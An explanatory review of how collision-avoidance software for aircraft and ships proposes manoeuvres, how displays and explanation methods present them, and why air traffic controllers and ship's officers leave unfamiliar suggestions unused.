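# Explaining machine-suggested manoeuvres in collision avoidance, and why unfamiliar ones go unused

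## How conflicts between aircraft or ships are resolved, and where software proposes a manoeuvre

Aircraft and ships keep clear of one another by changing course, speed or, in the air, altitude, well before they come close. An air traffic controller, pilot or ship's officer usually works out the change. Software can also work it out, often in a fraction of a second, and display it as an *advisory*, a proposed manoeuvre that the person may accept, change or reject. Engineers have built many such tools for air traffic control, but few have reached daily use. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, attribute this to limited acceptance by controllers, who find that the tools are hard to interpret, don't account for operational constraints or don't fit the way they work.

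In this field, a *conflict* is a prediction that two craft will come closer than the required minimum distance. An actual breach of that minimum is a *loss of separation*. In *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025) count a predicted breach as a conflict only if it falls within a chosen look-ahead period. Many conflicts never lead to a loss of separation, because someone acts or the wind changes.

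### Who decides, and how quickly

An en-route controller directs aircraft flying between airports as they pass through a block of airspace called a sector. The controller's main duty is to keep aircraft apart by at least the *separation minimum*, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

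De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers resolve conflicts at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and part of Germany. They watched and talked with only two controllers at work, for two hours each, and supplemented this with earlier research. A controller first compares the flight levels of a pair of aircraft, then their directions, and considers speed only if doubt remains. Controllers find and solve most conflicts when a flight first calls in. For later conflicts, an orange diamond appears on the labels of both aircraft when the software predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. At two minutes the symbols flash red and yellow, though by then the controller has usually begun to act. Controllers can reasonably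 wait until a conflict becomes urgent, since some resolve without intervention.

Pilots normally fly what the controller clears them to fly. As a last resort, an onboard collision avoidance system issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), a spoken and displayed command to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed, and the pilot has seconds to respond. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) points out that controllers think in miles and feet, while the cockpit system calculates time to impact.

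A ship's officer generally has minutes to respond. Two ships at 15 knots, each five miles from the point where their tracks cross, will meet in twenty minutes. The officer may not make the decision alone. In the navy procedure that *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) uses for teaching, the officer of the deck tells the captain, who may not be on the bridge, about the other vessel, how close it will come and when, and the risk of collision, and recommends an action.

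The officer also has less freedom than the controller, because the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, set out which ships must manoeuvre. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the main cases. Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it overtakes. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed unless it has to act to prevent a collision. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that "safe distance" has no standard quantitative definition, so a programmer writing software to flag conflicts at sea has to choose a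 threshold that the rules do not supply.

### How close will they come?

In the air and at sea, the basic measure is the *closest point of approach* (CPA), the smallest distance two craft will reach if both keep their present course and speed. Let **r** be the position of one craft relative to the other, and **v** its velocity relative to the other. Then the distance at the CPA is

d = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

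In two dimensions the numerator is the absolute value of r₁v₂ − r₂v₁. If one craft is treated as fixed, the other moves past it in a straight line, and d is the perpendicular distance from the fixed craft to that line. The time until they are closest is t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|². If t is negative, the two are already moving apart, and their present distance is the smallest it will be.

Two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots. A flies east and B flies north, and each is 80 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. B's position relative to A is (80, −80) miles and its relative velocity is (−480, 480) knots. The numerator is 80 × 480 − 80 × 480 = 0, so the aircraft are on course to collide in ten minutes.

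Now turn A six degrees to the right, so that it passes behind B. The relative velocity becomes (−477.4, 530.2), the numerator about 4,224, and d is 4,224 / 713.4, or 5.9 miles. Other changes work as well:

| Change to aircraft A | Distance at CPA | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Collision |
| Turn right 6 degrees | 5.9 miles | 8.4 miles off its route when level with the crossing point |
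| Slow from 480 to 432 knots | 5.9 miles | About a minute late at the crossing point |
| Turn right 15 degrees | 14.8 miles | 21.4 miles off its route when level with the crossing point |

These figures assume that the manoeuvre happens instantly and that there is no wind. Controllers allow for such uncertainties by adding a buffer to the 5 miles, and a controller who prefers a wide buffer would find 5.9 miles too close. Moving either aircraft up or down 1,000 feet would also resolve the conflict without a turn, provided it reached the new altitude in time.

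Several solutions are therefore safe, but controllers prefer some to others. De Rooij and colleagues report that controllers learn a set of standard solutions in training and on the job, and that these are enough for most conflicts. When tracks cross at right angles, the usual solution is to send the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Here the speeds are equal, so the rule does not determine which aircraft moves. Controllers rarely use speed changes. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) also reports this, though the studies it reviews disagree on whether controllers favour turns or changes of level. In one of those studies, students with three hours of training chose a speed change 19 percent of the time, more than twice as often as they chose a turn.

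Controllers may have a sound reason, beyond habit, for not normally slowing a cruising airliner. It flies near its best speed and has little room to speed up or slow down, so some aircraft may be unable to slow to 432 knots at some heights. Controllers do slow flights inbound to an airport, and sometimes add a speed change when two tracks converge at a shallow angle. The slower speed in the table is still an *unfamiliar option*, meaning a workable manoeuvre that the operator would not normally choose.

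An advisory that was sound when the software computed it can become unsafe while someone thinks about it, and delay also leaves fewer options. If nobody acts until the orange diamond appears, the six-degree turn gives only 3.8 miles of separation, and A must turn about eight degrees to restore 5. At the two-minute alert, A must turn 21 degrees, and slowing down is no longer an option because A would have to drop to about 330 knots at once.

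At sea, the same geometry calls for a different manoeuvre. Under Rule 15, as reproduced by i-law, A must give way because B is on its starboard side, and must avoid crossing ahead of B if circumstances allow. B should keep its course and speed. A six-degree turn by A would be poor seamanship even if it produced enough room. Under Nautical Know How's *Rule 8*, an alteration should be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel", and ships should avoid a series of small ones, because the other ship's officer has to be able to see what is happening. In controlled airspace the controller directs both aircraft, so a turn doesn't have to be large enough for the other crew to notice.

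### Where software enters

Most tools that controllers now use do not suggest manoeuvres. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced British systems, iFACTS and iTEC, which predict trajectories, flag possible conflicts and let a controller test a clearance before issuing it, but do not suggest one. Maastricht went further in 2024 with a display that marks which headings and speeds are blocked and leaves the controller to choose from the rest. The centre's planned next system, ARGOS, is meant to detect conflicts and also indicate conflict-free options, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*.

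In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) switched on SMART, an AI planning tool, in the airspace around Washington. It advises the managers who plan traffic flows hours to weeks ahead. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that built it says controllers remain in charge of keeping planes apart. By contrast, tools that propose separation manoeuvres are mostly still in the laboratory. The furthest developed include those of Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

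How a program arrives at its proposal affects how odd the proposal will look. The planner of Zou and colleagues, for example, searches over trajectories. It lays a grid over the sector and, from the aircraft's present position, discards every cell that would require too sharp a turn, cause too much delay or lead through a conflict. It then moves to the remaining cell with the lowest total of flying time so far and estimated time to the exit, and repeats until it has a complete path. On a 5-mile grid of Dutch airspace, the fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds on average. The planner holds speed constant, partly because en-route controllers seldom change it, so it could never propose the slow-down in the table.

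Searches with fewer such restrictions tend to produce strange results. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, observe that optimised trajectories are often mathematically valid but look erratic or robotic to controllers, and are awkward to express in standard radio phrases. Their program, Mallard, starts from a ranked list of manoeuvres that experts already use. It takes the earliest conflict, tries the top-ranked manoeuvre, simulates the whole sector up to an hour ahead, and backtracks if the manoeuvre causes problems elsewhere. The simulations include shifting winds, slow pilots and fifteen minutes of radio silence. Mallard accepts the first complete safe plan it finds, which may not be the shortest. Its tests so far cover simplified scenarios.

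Repulsion rules calculate a manoeuvre without a search. In the version that Rahman and colleagues study for drones, the program predicts the closest point of approach (CPA) and pushes the aircraft away from the intruder along the line that would join them there. If they are predicted to pass 2 miles apart in ten minutes and the minimum is 5 miles, the aircraft must make up 3 miles, which takes roughly 18 knots of extra velocity in that direction. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) explains that if both aircraft follow the rule, they move apart without having to communicate. On a perfect collision course, the predicted miss distance is zero, so the push has no direction and the programmer has to supply one.

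A closely related method picks the smallest change of velocity that gets the aircraft out of conflict. For A and B, that means slowing A by about 22 knots and turning it about 2.5 degrees to the right, which restores exactly 5 miles of separation. Controllers usually give headings in steps of five degrees, leave a buffer and don't change speed, so this manoeuvre differs from their practice in all three respects. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes a ship version that avoids part of the problem by including the collision regulations as constraints in the calculation.

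In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and over many runs comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Its designers decide which actions it can propose. The program in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) can only propose speeding up, slowing down or holding speed, so its proposals could never match those of the planner of Zou and colleagues, even for the same crossing aircraft. Such programs also tend to issue many small corrections, such as three turns of 10 degrees where a controller would order one of 30. Carvell and colleagues combine these small steps into a single instruction before it is sent.

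The remaining approach is to imitate controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recorded how controllers solved conflicts and trained a neural network to match pictures of each situation with the turn the controller had chosen. The resulting proposals should look familiar, but the method needs a lot of data. Each controller solved 36 conflicts, too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers had to construct the personal versions from regularities they found in each controller's choices. The pooled model for the first group drew on 720 solutions and worked adequately. Imitation also copies whatever the controller does badly, so the researchers built a second program that ignored controllers' preferences and combined reinforcement learning with a repulsion rule.

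### Consent and veto

An advisory also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers it. De Rooij and colleagues distinguish *management by consent*, where the software carries out a proposal only after the controller explicitly accepts it, from *management by exception*, where it goes ahead unless the controller vetoes the proposal within a set time. They favour consent for any proposal that would move a flight the controller is directing by hand. SMART also works by consent. FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review each suggestion before anyone acts on it, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (2026).

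The choice between consent and veto matters a good deal for unfamiliar manoeuvres. If a controller is busy or unconvinced and does nothing, the proposal goes unused under consent but takes effect under veto. *Acceptance*, meaning that the advisory is carried out as given, can therefore be high under veto even if nobody agreed with the manoeuvre or looked at it closely. Waiting for an objection also takes time that the aircraft may not have. If the software waits a full minute, A and B each fly another 8 miles towards the crossing, and the six-degree turn leaves 5.3 miles between them instead of 5.9.

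## How options are displayed and explained

Under either a consent or a veto rule, the controller has to judge an advisory from what is on the screen, and designers disagree about how much to show. Some draw a single line, while others add the traffic that makes the manoeuvre necessary, the paths the algorithm rejected, or a comparison with a manoeuvre the controller might have preferred. *Transparency* is how much a display reveals about the situation and the reasons behind an advisory. An *explanation* is text or graphics that designers add to show why the software chose that advisory.

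An explanation can describe the traffic situation, how the algorithm works or why one option is better than another. Aircraft A and B from the earlier example are on course to collide in ten minutes. "B will reach the crossing point at the same time as A" describes the traffic. "The program searched 400 paths and kept the one with the least delay" describes the algorithm. "Turning A six degrees delays it by a few seconds, and slowing it down delays it by a minute" gives a reason to prefer the turn. A controller who believes one of these statements could still want the other two.

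The literature doesn't always distinguish transparency from explanation. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, point out that a fully disclosed neural network would be transparent and still explain nothing to an air traffic controller (ATCO). They also count "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" as an explanation, even if the software's logic stays secret. That message explains why somebody must act, but not why one aircraft should turn rather than the other, or why either should turn at all.

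Zou and Borst (2026), who designed displays for supervising drones near airports, divide transparency more finely in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*. Their *operational* transparency covers the proposed path, its purpose and its expected outcome. *Engineering* transparency covers the paths the algorithm explored, the cost it gave each one and the search itself. *Domain* transparency falls between the two and covers the limits that bind both human and software, such as the separation minimum or a drone's battery range. The taxonomy has no separate category for why one option is better than another, so an operator would have to work that out from the expected outcomes and the costs.

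### Showing only the manoeuvre

The simplest format is a line from the aircraft symbol that shows the proposed heading and speed. MAHALO, a European project that varied how transparent advisories were and how closely they matched each controller's habits, used this *vector line* as its least transparent display. For A, the line would point six degrees to the right of the current track. The controller can see the instruction but has to work out which other aircraft is involved, how far apart the two will pass and whether a smaller turn would be enough.

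ARTIMATION, another European project, used a more detailed baseline display. Hurter, Degas and colleagues call it the *black box* in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. It shows the proposed trajectories in different colours, the instructions in order along each path, and the smallest distance between the aircraft in yellow. A controller using the black box can read the 5.9 miles off the screen, while one using the other project's vector line has to estimate it.

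A ranked menu shows several manoeuvres side by side. The nearest example among the European prototypes is TAPAS, which Zou and Borst describe as using text tables to list details of the predicted closest approach and suggested actions with their expected outcomes. Ranking such a list requires a judgement about what matters. If the software ranks by time lost, the six-degree turn comes above the slow-down. If it ranks by distance from the planned route, the slow-down comes first, because A never leaves its route. A menu that doesn't name its criterion doesn't tell the controller why one option is above another. For their own path planner, Zou and colleagues suggest letting controllers set the weights, for instance between delay and separation.

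Menus also omit some manoeuvres without showing the controller why. A missing manoeuvre may be unsafe, may have ranked too low, or may be one the software cannot consider, such as slowing down when the planner holds speed constant.

### The solution space diagram

A *solution space diagram* marks every combination of heading and speed that would lead to a conflict for one selected aircraft. Any unmarked combination is available. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) construct the diagram in three steps in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*.

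1. **Find the conflicting relative velocities.** Draw a circle with a 5-mile radius around B, and two lines from A that just touch its sides. The lines enclose a narrow triangle called a *velocity obstacle*. If A's velocity relative to B points into the triangle, A will enter the circle. The aircraft are 113 miles apart, and arcsin(5/113) is 2.5 degrees, so the triangle extends 2.5 degrees either side of the line from A to B.
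2. **Shift the triangle by B's velocity.** A controller instructs A in terms of A's own heading and speed, so the triangle has to move from relative to actual velocities. B is flying north at 480 knots. Slide the triangle 480 knots north, and it contains every velocity of A that would cause a conflict.
3. **Keep only what A can fly.** Draw one circle for A's lowest speed and another for its highest. The usable part of the diagram is the ring between them.

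A velocity **v** for A conflicts with B if the angle φ between **v** − **v**_B and the line from A to B is smaller than arcsin(5/D), where D is their present distance in miles. The distance at the CPA is D sin φ, which agrees with the cross-product formula given earlier. Each additional nearby aircraft adds its own triangle. Velocities close to a triangle's tip nearly match the other aircraft's velocity, so a conflict there could be hours away. Rahman and colleagues' look-ahead period excludes such cases.

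A's present velocity is shown as an arrow from the centre of the diagram to the middle of the triangle. Any safe change in velocity has to move the arrowhead out of the triangle.

| New velocity for A | Angle from the triangle's centre line | Distance at CPA | Visible if the display shows only 480 knots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 knots, heading 090 (no change) | 0° | 0 | Yes, as blocked |
| 480 knots, heading 096 (six degrees right) | 3.0° | 5.9 miles | Yes, as free |
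| 480 knots, heading 084 (six degrees left) | 3.0°, on the other side | 5.9 miles | Yes, as free |
| 432 knots, heading 090 (slow-down) | 3.0° | 5.9 miles | No |
| 458 knots, heading 092.5 (smallest change) | 2.5° | 5.0 miles | No |

The right turn moves the arrowhead along the 480-knot circle, and the slow-down moves it straight back towards the centre. Both take it out of the triangle on the side where A passes behind B. They produce the same 5.9 miles because both end on practically the same line through the triangle's tip. The smallest change of velocity that takes the arrowhead out of the triangle is the shortest line from the arrowhead to the triangle's edge.

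The last column of the table depends on which version of the diagram the controller has. Borst, Westin and Hilburn, in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, describe the full diagram but used a simplified one in their simulator, a ring of headings at the aircraft's current speed. For A at 480 knots, headings from 085 to 095 are blocked and those on either side are free. The ring doesn't show the slow-down, so the controller has to find it by turning the mouse wheel, which changes the speed in steps of 10 knots, redraws the ring at a new radius and recalculates the blocked headings. A's present heading, 090, is still just blocked at 440 knots but is free at 430. The full diagram would show the controller at a glance that heading 090 is open at any speed below about 439 knots, and whether A can fly that slowly. If A's lowest speed were 450 knots,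 the inner circle would exclude the slow-down.

The ring is easier to read, and it has room for colour. In Borst and colleagues' version, red marks headings that would lead to a loss of separation within five minutes, and yellow marks those that would do so in five to twenty minutes. A and B have about nine and a half minutes, so the blocked headings would be yellow. A magenta line marks the heading to the aircraft's exit point. But the simplification favours turns, because a controller who doesn't touch the wheel won't learn that a change of speed would work.

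Both versions share some gaps. Nunes and colleagues note that the diagram can't show changes of altitude, so it leaves out the option of moving A up 1,000 feet. It also covers only one step ahead and doesn't show when A should turn back towards its route. A related display, the travel space representation, includes the return. It marks where the controller can place a single extra waypoint so that both the detour and the way back are free of conflict. It is less efficient when several aircraft are in the way, because one waypoint may not be enough.

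The diagram was designed for controllers who choose manoeuvres themselves, and it is now in daily use for that purpose. According to TU Delft (2024), Maastricht's LORD display of blocked headings and speeds grew out of this research. When software draws its advisory on top, the diagram also serves as an explanation, but only of the traffic situation. It shows that a turn of six degrees to the right is safe and how close that turn comes to the blocked area. A turn of six degrees to the left looks just as good on the diagram, although A would then cross ahead of B.

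### Showing what the algorithm tried

Hurter and colleagues built two displays from the records of a genetic algorithm's search. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. Each candidate is a set of trajectories, one for every aircraft. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the trajectories are and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order.

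The *heat map* overlays the trajectories that the program explored, each slightly blurred, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red. In the project's example, one flight can hold its course or turn left, while two others have to turn left. The point where green changes to red also shows how long each turn can be delayed, which a solution space diagram for the present moment does not show.

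A heat map depends on what the search covered, so an empty patch may be dangerous or just untried. The map can also fail to show which paths belong together. Suppose the search found two good solutions for A and B, one in which A turns and B holds its course, and one in which B turns and A holds. Holding course is then part of a good solution for each aircraft, but they collide if both do it. A solution space diagram avoids this problem by assuming B keeps its present velocity.

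The *storyboard* replaces the cloud of paths with a few pictures. A sequence shows how the proposed solution unfolds, another picture shows a workable but less efficient alternative, and a last one shows the *limit solution*, which is what the controller would have to do if nobody acted straight away. For A and B, the limit picture might show the 21-degree turn that A would need at the two-minute alert. The controller learns from it how much time there is to think and what the consequences of waiting would be. The alternative partly explains why one option is better than another, but the software chooses it, and it may not be the manoeuvre the controller had in mind.

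### Stated reasons and full plans

Text can describe the software's goal. MAHALO's most explanatory display combined the vector line, the solution space diagram and a written explanation. Nunes and colleagues had planned for this text to compare solutions, for example by showing that one deviated less from the flight path than another. According to Zou and Borst, the text in the finished display gave the target CPA and the software's purpose. Fennedy and colleagues describe the text as a table of when, what, how and why.

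A target CPA is quick to read and easy to check against the traffic. It rules out manoeuvres that fall short of the target, but gives no basis for choosing among those that meet it. "Keep 5.9 miles from B" justifies the six-degree turn and the slow-down equally well, so a controller can't tell from it why the software picked an odd manoeuvre over the usual one.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Bluebird's displays for two programs. The displays show which traffic matters and what the software plans to do next, with a scrolling list of current and recent clearances in the corner. One of the programs, Hawk, is rule-based. For a selected aircraft, it marks as *relevant* any other aircraft that poses a risk of a loss of separation. Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance, so controllers have to infer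 its strategy from the clearances it has already issued.

Falcon optimises the paths of several aircraft together and draws the resulting plans as magenta lines. It first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the traffic relevant to it. It then adds any traffic relevant to those aircraft. If aircraft B constrains aircraft A, and C constrains B, then C also counts as relevant to A. Including C can explain a manoeuvre that makes no sense when the controller looks only at A and B, but it adds more circles and lines to the screen. The plan also shows when A will return to its route. Neither the circles nor the lines show what was wrong with a different plan.

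Mallard, the Bluebird program that starts from experts' preferred manoeuvres, has a built-in record of its reasons. Kent and colleagues link each instruction to the manoeuvre it belongs to and the condition that triggers it, such as turning left once the lateral separation exceeds 5 miles. A controller could use that record to trace an instruction back to a recognisable tactic. This explains how the algorithm works in terms controllers already use, which is possible because the designers wrote the tactics down.

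### Why this and not that?

People who ask "why turn right?" usually have in mind something else they would have done. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on the idea from psychology that each why-question contains an implicit "rather than". One can explain why a vehicle took a certain road by supposing that it hadn't and looking for what would have gone wrong, such as a longer journey. This is called a *contrastive explanation*.

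*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for ships. Its planner tries a set of course and speed changes, gives each resulting trajectory a penalty and proposes the one with the lowest. The penalty is the sum of seven terms, which cover collision risk, compliance with the collision regulations, deviation from the planned speed and course, and abrupt changes. The explanation compares the proposal, called the *fact*, with an alternative, called the *foil*. One foil is always the original route. Another is the lowest-penalty trajectory with some feature an officer might ask about, such as a reduced speed or a turn to port (left).

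The software subtracts the costs term by term and picks the term on which the proposal improves most over the foil. It then puts that term in a form an officer can use, giving collision risk as a distance at the CPA and a breach of the regulations as a rule number. A text template supplies the rest of the sentence. The software also simulates the encounter ahead of time, in five-second steps, so the explanation appears before the ship has to start its manoeuvre.

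Suppose A and B are ships, and the planner proposes a starboard turn for A. The officer wonders why A shouldn't slow down instead. With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

| Cost term | Starboard turn (fact) | Slow down (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Deviation from planned speed | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Deviation from planned course | 5 | 0 | +5 |
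| Total | 9 | 13 | −4 |

The largest improvement is in speed, so the explanation would be that the turn keeps A closer to its planned speed. It would leave out the course deviation, on which slowing down is better, because Jose and colleagues draw the explanation only from terms on which the proposal is better, to avoid overloading the officer. But someone who cares more about staying on course than about keeping speed would need the course deviation figure to disagree.

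The choice of foil matters just as much. The researchers selected the features by hand for each scenario, guessing what a seafarer would ask. A foil must be a trajectory that the planner considered, and the proposal has the lowest total cost of those, so the comparison always favours the proposal. An officer who thinks the planner weighs the costs wrongly can still see which cost decided the matter, but no comparison is available if the planner never generated the officer's preferred manoeuvre.

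### Explaining a program that learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning makes explanation harder, because the program has no list of tactics to display and often no search to replay. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a Project Bluebird case study built around a hypothetical trial in live airspace, describes a network with only about 8,320 adjustable numbers. It takes in bearings, distances and deviations from route, and outputs a probability for each possible instruction. Even in a network this small, nobody can tell from the numbers why it favours one instruction over another. According to the case study, the explanation needed also depends on the audience. A controller needs to know, within seconds, why this aircraft should turn now and by this much. A developer investigating an odd recommendation needs the network's internal estimates, and a regulator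 needs evidence that relates the program's behaviour to the standards for human controllers.

Most current methods explain the algorithm's workings. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, implements three of them. *Saliency maps* highlight the aircraft that most influenced a decision, using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a program's output. *Action heat maps* plot what the program would do across a range of situations, unlike ARTIMATION's heat maps, which plot many paths in a single situation. They show where the program switches from one action to another. The third method changes the program itself by splitting the work between specialised networks, with readable rules that show whether the program is currently prioritising following the route or avoiding traffic.

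Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, measure influence more directly. Their program estimates Q, the total future reward it expects from each action, and they calculate how much the highest Q would change if each input changed slightly:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

where s is the list of inputs. A bar chart displays the results. As the aircraft nears a no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates grow, which the researchers interpret as attention to safety. The test involved one aircraft and a zone that never moved, however, so those bars measure the network's sensitivity to a change it never met in training. And even a sound saliency chart wouldn't tell a controller whether B's position counted in favour of turning right or against it.

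Breaking the reward into parts comes closer to explaining why one option wins. Suppose the program has one reward estimate for separation, another for staying on route and a third for avoiding needless instructions. For A, comparing "turn right" with "hold course" part by part would show that separation outweighs the other two. Zou and colleagues cite a 2021 Delft thesis by Herman that applied this technique to air traffic control. The Bluebird case study describes it mainly as a tool for developers, who can check whether the program has learned to put safety before efficiency in general.

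The same case study considers two signals of confidence. One is the program's running estimate of future reward. A sudden drop may mean that the situation is getting worse, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that low expected reward isn't the same as expected failure, and that researchers would have to check how the estimate relates to actual safety margins. The other is *entropy*, which is high when the program spreads its probabilities evenly over several actions. A controller would want to know whether it is high because the program can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, or because several actions are equally good, as turning A six degrees left or right would be if only distance counted.

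Other researchers explain a decision by changing what the program does and comparing the results. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) selects one of a program's runs, then makes the program deviate from it to see whether the result is worse. On a simulated swinging arm, every deviation from the selected run took longer, which the paper treats as evidence that the program had chosen well. When the run was selected with an older method, some deviations were shorter, so the explanation would have justified a poor choice.

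A *counterfactual explanation* changes the situation instead of the action, describing a similar case in which the program would have decided differently. For A, the explanation might be that it could have kept its heading and speed if B had been flying at 430 knots. This shows that B's speed made the turn necessary, and a controller can check it against the geometry. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied such explanations to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

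## Five explanations of why an unfamiliar option goes unused

Suppose the software advises a controller to slow aircraft A from 480 to 432 knots, and the controller turns it six degrees to the right instead. Perhaps the controller didn't see why slowing down would work. Or perhaps the controller did see why, but didn't want to delay A by a minute, knew of a local rule that the software ignores, had no time to check the advice, or distrusted the software. A log of accepted and rejected advisories would look the same in all five cases, but each calls for a different remedy. For example, a clearer explanation won't help if the manoeuvre breaks a local rule.

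### Conformance and why it matters

Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) traces much of the problem to a mismatch between how software and controllers solve conflicts. *Conformance* is how closely an advisory matches the individual controller's own solution to the same conflict, in both the manoeuvre and the apparent reasoning behind it. Controllers can't see the software's reasoning, so they infer it from what it proposes, as they would with a colleague. If the software proposes turning one aircraft behind another to save fuel, a controller who would have made the same turn because it needs little monitoring will probably assume that the software had the same reason.

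The idea goes back to Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. Rogers argued that people adopt a new technology more readily if it fits their values, experience and needs, which he called *compatibility*. He argued that they also consider its advantage over what it replaces, how hard it is to understand, whether they can try it and whether others can see the results. The slow-down falls short on several of these criteria. Controllers rarely use speed changes, the benefit of keeping A on its route is modest, and nobody can try the manoeuvre on live traffic first.

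But Rogers studied whether people adopt a technology at all, and a controller can adopt a tool while ignoring its advice. Westin gives the example of URET, a tool for detecting conflicts. Controllers often spotted conflicts before URET warned them, so they used it mainly to amend routes and to replace flight strips, the slips they use to keep track of each flight. Westin adds that researchers have yet to show that accepting a tool's individual proposals is linked to accepting the tool itself.

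Conformance also leaves open why a mismatch puts controllers off. Under any of the first four explanations, controllers would accept familiar manoeuvres more often than unfamiliar ones, so that finding alone can't tell the four apart. These results could:

| Why the controller refuses | What should reduce refusals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't understand the option | An explanation that improves answers to questions about it | Understanding improves and acceptance doesn't |
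| Prefers other margins or trade-offs | The same type of manoeuvre with a different margin or cost | Controllers with very different preferences refuse equally often |
| It breaks a rule or working practice | Adding the rule to the software | Refusals differ between colleagues in one sector, and not between sectors |
| Checking takes too long | More time, or an advisory that arrives before the controller has a plan | Refusals are just as common with time to spare |
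| Distrusts the source | Attributing the same manoeuvre to a trusted colleague | The attribution makes no difference |

### The controller doesn't understand the option

An optimising program usually presents one answer without showing the calculation behind it. Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn, who worked on a European advisory tool called CORA, argued that controllers can quickly infer the reason for a manoeuvre they might have thought of themselves. The reason for an unfamiliar one is much harder to infer. An explanation should therefore raise acceptance of unfamiliar manoeuvres more than of familiar ones. Westin and colleagues, who ran the MAHALO experiments, expected transparency to help most where human and software disagree.

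A controller can see on the solution space diagram that an option is safe and still not know why the software prefers it. If researchers explain only that the option is safe and acceptance doesn't rise, they haven't ruled out that controllers leave it unused because they don't know the software's reason for preferring it. The researchers would have to ask controllers about both the option's safety and that reason.

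### The controller wants a different margin or trade-off

Algorithms and controllers often minimise different things. According to Westin, algorithms tend to take account of detours and fuel, while controllers look for a robust solution that takes little effort to carry out and monitor. For a right-angle crossing like that of A and B, Westin lists four solutions that change only heading: turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B ahead of A, or turn both slightly. Any of them could be optimal, depending on the criteria and their weights.

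The choice between the turn and the slow-down also depends on whether the detour or the delay matters more, so the software and the controller can choose differently even when they agree on every number.

If this explanation is right, explaining an advisory should make controllers more likely to agree with it when their own margin is similar to the software's, and less likely when it is very different. Westin and colleagues point out that controllers can compare the two more easily when they can see the software's planned passing distance between two aircraft. Average acceptance could stay flat while many individual answers change, so researchers have to record each controller's usual margin beforehand.

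How controllers refuse a suggestion would also help show why they refused it. A controller who prefers a wider margin can keep the proposed turn and add five degrees, while one who doesn't understand the proposal is more likely to discard it and start again.

### The option breaks a rule or working practice

Kirwan and Flynn found that controllers have "no-no's", workable manoeuvres that they avoid. Westin's examples include turning one aircraft ahead of another and climbing an aircraft that is close to its destination. The six-degree left turn for A is a "no-no" because it crosses ahead of B. Controllers also try to treat flights fairly and to avoid causing a new conflict elsewhere.

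Some of these practices exist because controllers work in teams. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers, one of whom said that in live operations "there is no room for creativity", because it makes a controller unpredictable to colleagues. That controller preferred solutions that colleagues would accept without discussion. So a manoeuvre can be safe, well understood and attractive to the controller considering it, but still be a poor choice for the team.

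If rules and practices are the cause, refusals should cluster by place. In CORA's trials, controllers from Lisbon preferred turns and those from Malmö preferred changes of level. Local practice could explain this, but so could a shared taste acquired in training. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reports similar uncertainty about the causes, with regional conventions, airspace structure and individual habit all playing a part. Putting both groups in the same invented sector with the same rules could separate the causes. Refusals based on a local rule should then disappear, while the controllers' own preferences should remain.

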